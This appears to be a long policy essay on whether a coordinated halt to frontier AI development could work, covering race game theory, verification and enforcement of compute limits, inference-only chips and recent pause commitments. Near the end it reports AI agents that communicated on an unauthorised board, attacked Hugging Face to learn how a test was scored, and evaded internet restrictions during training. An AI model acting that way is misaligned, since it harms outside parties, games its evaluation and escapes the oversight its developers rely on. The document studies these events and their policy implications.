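These are the possible results for one state at parity, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1:

| Choices | Chance that it wins safely | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races, rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
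| It pauses, rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

The two thresholds come from comparing these rows. If the rival pauses, pausing as well lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. Pausing is then worthwhile if a catastrophe is more than 19.5 ÷ 12.3, or about 1.6, times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe win by 24.3 points but the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7, since the rival will probably win and may lose control anyway. A state should therefore pause alone only if this ratio, C, is above about 8.9.

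Roussel and colleagues' general formulas give the same results. Let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ, which is 1.5 here, and let *Q* be the other state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, which is 0.5 at parity. A state should match a rival's pause if

C > W × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *Q* / (1 − *s*) − 1 = 1.59,

and should pause even if its rival races if

C > *s* × W × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *Q* / (1 − *s*) − 1 = 8.86.

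If W is 0.7, because the loser would share some of the benefits, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

### What the gap between the thresholds means

C is easier to judge when expressed as a gamble. Suppose a government is certain to lose to a rival, but could instead take a gamble that ends in either a safe win or a catastrophe. With W at 1, a government whose C is 1.6 would accept up to a 39% chance of catastrophe, while one whose C is 8.9 would accept no more than 10%. Accepting a 39% risk of everyone dying is reckless by most standards, but even a government willing to do so is already at the point where it should match a rival's pause.

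When C is between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust game, in which each will pause only if it is confident enough that the other will too. At parity, it has to be about 79% confident if C is 2, 31% if C is 4, and 3% if C is 8. The more both governments fear losing control, the less proof each needs that the other will pause.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The table compares two equally capable states with two whose capabilities differ by 0.2, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

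| World | What happens | At parity | With a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A clear lead thus makes it much easier for a pause to start even if the states don't trust each other. The leader can risk stopping, and if C is high enough, the state behind prefers to stop too, because racing would give it only a modest chance of winning and might kill everyone. If C is lower, the state behind tries to overtake.

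*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar game and also found that falling behind led to riskier choices. This game also has two risk thresholds. Among players who never change strategy, racing is the only stable outcome below about 52%, and safety is the only one above about 92%. These figures are much higher than 15% partly because an accident in this game wipes out only the unsafe player's own winnings.

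### How much depends on the assumptions

The thresholds depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers them from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2, a bigger change than lowering W to 0.7. In the formula, σ measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always wins.

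The 15% risk is based on surveys, including one in which 38 to 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those researchers were not estimating how much danger racing adds. If racing carried a 5% risk but gave the same increase in speed, the thresholds would rise to about 6.8 and 32, and even a fairly cautious government might refuse to match a rival's pause.

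No real pause would be perfectly safe either. If a state that paused still had a 5% chance of losing control after winning, and the other figures stayed the same, the thresholds would be about 2.7 and 13.8.

The assumption that both states agree about C may matter most, because one government's disbelief can be enough to make both race. Suppose that at parity a worried government puts C at 4 and a sceptical one puts it at 1. The sceptical government races whatever the other does, and the worried one then does better to race too, because its C is below 8.9.

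Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These are fairly weak evidence of how the leaders who would decide see the risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a high W and a low C. They also expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

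A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president has to think about the next election. A commenter on the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that getting superintelligence soon could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives for a very long time. An ageing leader might therefore accept risks that most citizens would refuse.

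A pause is probably harder to arrange with more than two competitors. Roussel and colleagues expect this, based on the 2013 model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. But rivalry is only part of the incentive to race, which the 2026 paper divides into impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Merging all the developers into one would remove the contest but leave the impatience, and the merged company would still not bear all of the harm it might cause others.

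### Adding time

Governments and companies can change their minds every year, but in the model by Roussel and colleagues they choose only once. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, analyses both single and repeated choices. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

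In the single-choice version, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If either speeds up, both pay a shared cost. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > shared cost,

where *x* is the slower country's chance of coming first. Otherwise they are in a trust game.

Suppose *x* is 18%, as in the parity example above, and coming first is worth 1 more than coming second. The game changes when the shared cost reaches 0.32. If that cost represents a 15% chance of catastrophe, the catastrophe has to be about 2.1 times as bad as winning is good, not far from the 1.6 in Roussel and colleagues' model. The models give different results for pausing alone. In the RAND model, the shared cost is the same whether one country speeds up or both do, so a country that holds back alone gives up its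 chance of winning without making anyone safer.

In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Each can threaten to speed up permanently if the other does. This threat works best when AGI is far off. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the countries can expect nine more years of ordinary business, which either would put at risk by speeding up, but if the chance is 50%, they can expect only one. The threat also works only if both countries earn more before AGI by going steadily than by both speeding up. That is uncertain, because faster development costs more but also brings new products sooner.

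*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also suggests that waiting makes restraint harder. In its model of two firms, safety research gradually raises the safe level of capability. Equally capable firms both pause if they are slightly above that level, but race if they are far above it. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, yet racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

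Secrecy has a different effect once firms can hold back. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of rivals' abilities made a race safer. Both can be right, because a team without an agreement can use knowledge of a rival's progress to judge when it has to cut corners, while a team with one can use it to check whether the rival is cheating. Publishing every laboratory's progress before there is any agreement could therefore do harm.

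*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise found that risks which accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the trust-game payoffs above in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, above all that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They argue that this same belief makes racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

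A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system strong enough to defeat every army could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. Gaining that large an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer a shared halt to winning the race.

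This is a strong reply to someone who holds that belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, a rival has less reason to attack, but each state also has less reason to race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this lowers W, which makes a pause easier. Leonard Dung co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

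Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a frightened but rational government goes ahead. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers equally bad. Building is therefore the smaller risk. To persuade the government to hold back, an agreement would need checks credible enough to lower the 20% to below 10%.

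### The case that a pause hands the lead to China

Opponents of a moratorium mostly fear that China would continue if America stopped. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to reach superintelligence.

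The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that even a mutual agreement could last. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever, so each would be too tempted to break the agreement.

Hunter Ash, whom the post also quotes, objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, so an attacker has to fear retaliation. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics say, building it is the same act as using it. A country that has kept its promise not to build it therefore has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

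The post replies that the chance of doom needed for a state to prefer a shared pause to racing alone depends on how bad doom is. If winning has value W and doom has value −D, the chance must be above W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

That answers Ash's figure but not his point about retaliation. In the post's model, doom is equally likely whoever builds, so a state should never pause while its rival builds unless doom is certain. A state that had stopped would therefore need to discover cheating early enough to respond, and the dispute with Aschenbrenner and Ash is largely about whether inspectors could detect it in time.

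The American Enterprise Institute's objection to stopping alone is stronger at parity than when the United States is ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the objection holds at parity for any C below 8.9. When the capability gap is 0.2, a leader that pauses while its rival races still wins 62% of the time, and pausing alone is worthwhile once C exceeds 1.4. The United States has far more computing power than China, but nobody has measured its lead on the model's scale, and a long pause would erase that lead.

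It is also unclear whether China is racing for superintelligence. Alibaba's plan shows only what one company wants. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race, but warn that the United States could provoke it to. In a trust game, a government that announces it will win no matter what gives its rival a good reason to race, even if the rival would have preferred to stop.

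## How a worldwide halt could be checked and enforced

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments once tried to put a dangerous technology under worldwide control while only one country had it. On 14 June 1946, ten months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The plan would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every operation that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The authority would also have licensed safer uses, such as making radioactive materials for medicine, and sent inspectors to look for secret work.

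Most of this came from a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced in March. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the others who wrote it doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because a plant that serves power stations can also make material for bombs. If the authority alone could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge anyone's purpose.

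Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out the controls.

Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors and stopped its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto and expected America's allies to outvote it in the authority. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,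 but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Perhaps no plan could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two more in the Pacific while the talks were going on. But the refusal to admit inspectors eventually ended. In 1987, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recalls, the two countries agreed in a treaty to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The treaty covered only certain missiles, which both sides could count, and it needed no world authority.

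### Why plans for AI centre on chips

Developers need training data, algorithms and chips to make a frontier model. Data and algorithms are information, so people can copy them and send them abroad in seconds. Chips are physical, like uranium, which makes them harder to copy or move. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, points out that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have much of it.

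Even fewer companies can make the chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China has tried hardest to make everything at home, but the statistician William Fithian said in an interview with Nautilus that it still needs components from abroad.

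Training a frontier model is also hard to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in late 2026. A country that wanted to do this secretly would have to explain why a site was using as much electricity as a city for months.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries would be the first members of the coalition's executive council.

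Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, so companies could go on using that model but could not train another like it from scratch. Scher and colleagues set the limit cautiously low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

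The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, informers and intelligence agencies. They could also demand to inspect a suspicious site. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

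Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. After that, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or an air strike. Scher and colleagues admit that neither leading government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to any of this.

### What sixteen chips could do, and the case for restricting research

The simplest way to cheat would be to train slowly on a cluster just small enough to escape registration. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If each runs at half that speed in practice, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, they would need about two years.

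The same cluster would pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so the cap on unregistered clusters cannot ensure that the coalition sees every run it is supposed to monitor.

Better algorithms would weaken the upper limit as well. If researchers found a way to get the same result from a tenth of the computing, the four years would shrink to about five months. At the usual estimate of a threefold gain each year, which Scher and colleagues also use, a tenfold gain would take just over two years. To keep the four years, the coalition would then have to lower the cap from 16 chips to fewer than two, and to less than one after three years of such gains. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and don't think anyone should.

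Progress can also come in jumps, with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

Their draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose AI, into other approaches that might lead to superintelligence, and into anything that would make cheating harder to detect. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview those people and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be a sign of forbidden research.

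The draft's restrictions on research are the part that most resembles what Joy asked for in 2000, and the hardest to reconcile with free inquiry. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But a bomb design has few other uses, while a better way to train a neural network might come from someone studying proteins or weather, and the central idea might fit on a page. A ban broad enough to cover such work would affect many people with no interest in superintelligence.

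A narrower rule that took away companies' large clusters might achieve much of the same result. Companies would have less computing for experiments, which should slow the search for better methods even if everyone could still think and publish freely. If methods improved 1.5 times a year instead of 3 times, as in the example of a freeze on power, a tenfold gain would take nearly six years instead of about two.

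AI systems that do research could make a halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could automate much of its own development, because after that point restrictions on training would no longer be enough. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once dangerous models exist, governments have to control how people run them. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, so a halt that began now would probably need to limit the use of existing models for AI research.

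### Checking what a chip is doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to work out whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one, which engineers call inference. Both use the same hardware and similar arithmetic, but the chips communicate differently. When thousands of chips train a model together, they have to share their adjustments to it repeatedly. A full set of adjustments to a model with a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, is two terabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a user is about six kilobytes.

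Inspectors could therefore limit how much data can pass between small groups of chips. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that such limits separated training from inference in tests on AI chips. Inspectors could also tap the network cables and analyse the traffic, which reveals more but is more intrusive. Neither method is a permanent solution, because engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips.

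*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three other checks and says how strict each would have to be.

- Inspectors could make the chips perform a set calculation, or prove that particular data fills their memory, so that over 95% of their computing was accounted for and little was left for training.
- They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the half-finished model.
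- They could run a sample of the declared work again on their own computers and compare the answers. This would have to leave less than 0.01% of the output available for smuggling data out.

The last method benefits from random sampling. If a cheat falsified one answer in a thousand and inspectors repeated 5,000 chosen at random, they would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one false answer. But the post's author knew of no prototype of any of the three methods that was good enough.

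Some simpler checks could start sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to confirm where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. They think governments could introduce all of these methods within about a year. They wrote about American export controls but expect the same methods to help with international agreements. A government could therefore begin building the verification system before deciding whether to join a halt.

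### Secret sites and warning time

None of these checks works on a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, estimates that governments would fail to find sites smaller than roughly 10,000 H100s, even if the owners didn't try to hide them. Larger sites might also go undetected if their owners did try.

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on what the halt forbids. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement in a little over two days. It would need at least three to five years to match the training of Astra, if Fithian's estimate is right and the hidden chips were as fast as OpenAI's. Governments could therefore prevent secret work at the frontier much more easily than they could enforce MIRI's limit, which would require finding nearly every chip before anyone hid it.

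A hidden project also matters less if others have time to respond. *AI breakout time* takes this idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose limits on enriched uranium were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough for a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a cheat would need to get from the permitted level of capability to a dangerous one. The post argues that as the permitted level rises, this time shrinks faster than the gap between the two levels, because better models help researchers build the next ones. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to the dangerous level would take less time than going from 60% to 80%.

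*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that the warning time can shrink even if everyone complies. It examines Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop at the level of the best human experts in 2035 and start again in 2040. If factories keep making chips during the five-year stop, a secret project can use more of them each year. An advance that would take 12 months at the start would take three once the project had four times the computing power. If the other country needed six months to notice and respond, it could act in time at the start of the stop but not by then.

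### Chips that cannot train

*Hardwired Pause*, an October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers, proposes to stop that growth by having factories make "inference-only" chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. The researchers include David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who also runs a group opposed to AI development. Fithian and two others, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

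To train a model, a chip has to change the model's numbers millions of times. The simplest inference-only chip has the numbers of one approved model built into its circuits, so it can answer questions but can't change the model. Other designs would leave out or restrict operations that training needs. Companies already make chips for single models, but few customers want one because a better model soon replaces the one it runs. A pause would remove that drawback. Holliday adds that the chips would stop AI systems, as well as people, from training a successor.

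Chips already sold are the plan's weak point, and it deals with them in stages. Governments would first find and register them, and inspectors would then check that owners used them only for inference. Owners would phase out the old chips as factories made enough inference-only ones. AI chips tend to lose most of their value within about five years, so replacing them gradually would cost much less than confiscating them. Some of the old chips could go to internationally governed research centres, where scientists would use them openly for declared projects.

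In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) writes that governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian's reason is that companies that buy millions of dollars' worth of equipment report it to the tax authorities to claim deductions. This is good evidence about American companies but weaker evidence about a government that started hiding chips before the agreement.

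Epoch AI says the world's AI chips could draw 30 GW at the end of 2025, enough to run about 20 million H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. The missing 0.1% would be 20,000 H100s, twice the number that governments could overlook according to *How to Catch a GPU*. If one country had all of them, it could repeat Astra's training in about two years. More probably, they would be scattered among many owners who could not combine them without attracting attention.

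Holliday and Fithian expect the pause to last about ten years, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They studied only a plan in which both the United States and China want to pause and each can verify that the other has done so. People could still get more out of existing models during the pause, because a model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer, and the supply of inference-only chips would keep growing. If an approved model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, engineers could not correct the model itself, because its numbers would be fixed in the chip. They would have to filter its answers or replace the chip.

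### The benefits people would give up

Both plans let people keep using existing AI. MIRI's plan also exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. People would lose any benefits of better general models, and Barnett and his co-authors consider this loss the main reason not to delay.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent every death from its first day, a ten-year delay would allow 600 million deaths that it could have prevented, or about 7% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 7 percentage points. If superintelligence prevented one death in ten, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, but the case for a delay depends on how much of that risk ten more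 years would remove. They might remove very little if people did not use the time for safety research.

### Who would control the enforcers

An authority that can inspect any data centre and decide which research is legal could abuse those powers. Some critics of a pause fear that such powers would make a permanent world tyranny more likely, which they consider as bad as the danger from AI. Scher and colleagues reply that racing to build superintelligence is worse, because whoever controlled the first obedient one, perhaps one to ten people, might have power that nobody could challenge. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before it brought the benefit.

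How much power the enforcers need also depends on the plan. A government can watch a few thousand large data centres and a handful of chip factories with no more access to private life than it needs to inspect power stations. It would need much more to police research or home computers. The hardwired pause needs less surveillance of people, but it would give power to the companies whose models were built into the chips, because they would have no new competitors for ten years. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that regulators would have to prevent these companies from exploiting their position.

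Penalties are even harder to impose when a great power breaks the rules. Sanctions might stop a small country, but the United States and China would lead the coalition, and neither is likely to let the other punish it. Baruch met the same obstacle when he tried to remove the veto. Short of war, the only serious penalty either could threaten the other with would probably be to resume development itself.

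### How a leading state could reassure the others

If the United States entered a halt with more chips and better models than anyone else, its rivals would be in the position that the Soviet Union refused in 1946. They might also fear what the United States would do if the halt failed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how a country that might acquire overwhelmingly powerful AI could convince others that it would not use the AI to destroy them. Giving that assurance is different from agreeing not to build the AI. Their aim is to make rivals less likely to start a war to prevent the United States from acquiring it.

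A government's promise is only convincing if the government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Suppose that breaking a public promise would do a government 10 units of harm through lost reputation, while overpowering its rivals would bring it 100 units of benefit. An aggressive government would make the same promise as a sincere one and break it later, so its rivals would learn nothing from hearing it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because penalties that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a sincere government may be succeeded by an insincere one, or power can change the intentions of people already in office.

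They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps after which the United States would find it very difficult to overpower anyone. Another measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide a model's behaviour, but a rival would have good reason to doubt this, since whoever holds the model can retrain it with different rules. Patell and Guest think the United States probably can't fully reassure rivals who are sure that it will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But rivals are likely to be unsure about both, and modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

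An American government that wanted to show restraint would also have to persuade other countries that it could restrain its companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Whether a halt has to be permanent and universal

A partial or temporary halt would still delay superintelligence somewhat, although anyone left out, or anyone who started again later, could still build it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without restraining others, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps two years. A halt therefore needs to cover everyone who could reach the frontier while it lasts. Few could today, but better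 algorithms and cheaper chips would increase that number.

Whether a temporary halt helps depends on what people do with the time. Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed halt once researchers had shown for years that they could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that people cannot indefinitely control systems that are faster and more intelligent than they are. If she is right, research into control would never make it safe to lift the halt, so people would have to keep it forever or find another basis for living with such machines. She proposes a kind of social contract with them.

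Restarting AI development would also be dangerous. Researchers might have saved up unpublished ideas, and unless the halt had also frozen the supply of training chips, companies could try them all on far larger computers. Safety methods tested on the old models would then have to work on models that were suddenly much more capable. Restarting in small steps, with a test after each, would reduce that danger, but the states involved would have to keep inspectors in place after the ban ended.

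## From the pause letter of 2023 to proposals to cap machine intelligence

### The pause that nobody made

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk.

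No laboratory paused, and no government required one to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a pause. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July. These events provide little evidence about whether an enforceable pause would have worked, because nobody tried to arrange one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. He argues that the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair objection to a pause meant for safety research. But governments could have used the six months to set up inspections, and a limit on new models would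 have disrupted far fewer businesses then than it would now.

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did sign a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not call for a halt to AI development.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a narrower request. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Because the prohibition has conditions for ending, it is a moratorium rather than relinquishment. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but the heads of the leading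 AI companies did not.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines two groups who disagree about whether superhuman AI should ever be built, and even someone running an AI company could sincerely hold the first view. Respondents also did not have to say whether they would still want a halt if China continued development.

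In earlier polls, support for the six-month pause varied with the wording. YouGov found 58 to 61% of Americans in favour, depending on how it put the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that let people give a neutral answer, found 51% in favour, 25% against and 20% neutral. Supporters outnumbered opponents each time, but a poll cannot show how many supporters would vote for a candidate because of the issue.

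### Promises to stop under certain conditions

Companies were more willing to promise to stop later if their models became too dangerous. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

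Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This matches Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a clear leader can pause while a state in a close race usually cannot. But Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

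By June, Anthropic was willing to support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). It also wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, did not believe the company really wanted to slow down. He cited Amodei's earlier writing. Anthropic's conditions did allow it to continue until its rivals agreed.

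That month Amodei also proposed a federal agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as regulators can ground aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

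In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It also reported that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

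The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not work out until the 20th, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. This fits Wiener's warning that a machine might finish before its operators understood what it was doing. OpenAI could still shut the agents down, so people had not lost control in the sense of being unable to stop them.

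Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, this incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved the same way could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He gives no calculation to support this. He adds that other companies, including his own, had similar but less serious incidents.

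Employees of AI companies had also begun to call for restraint. Amodei's essay links to their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its name with his proposal. Some went further and endorsed a ban. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the sponsors of an American bill that the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". A writer quoted by thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that some people in Silicon Valley want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. Someone who believes that others will finish the work anyway can sincerely want a law against it while continuing to do it.

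### What the companies halted

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work between August and December. The table uses two terms for stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, it practises tasks and receives scores.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
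| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | No fixed end, and over by late November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at spotting misuse |

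OpenAI's September halt followed another containment failure, in which an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI says the halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

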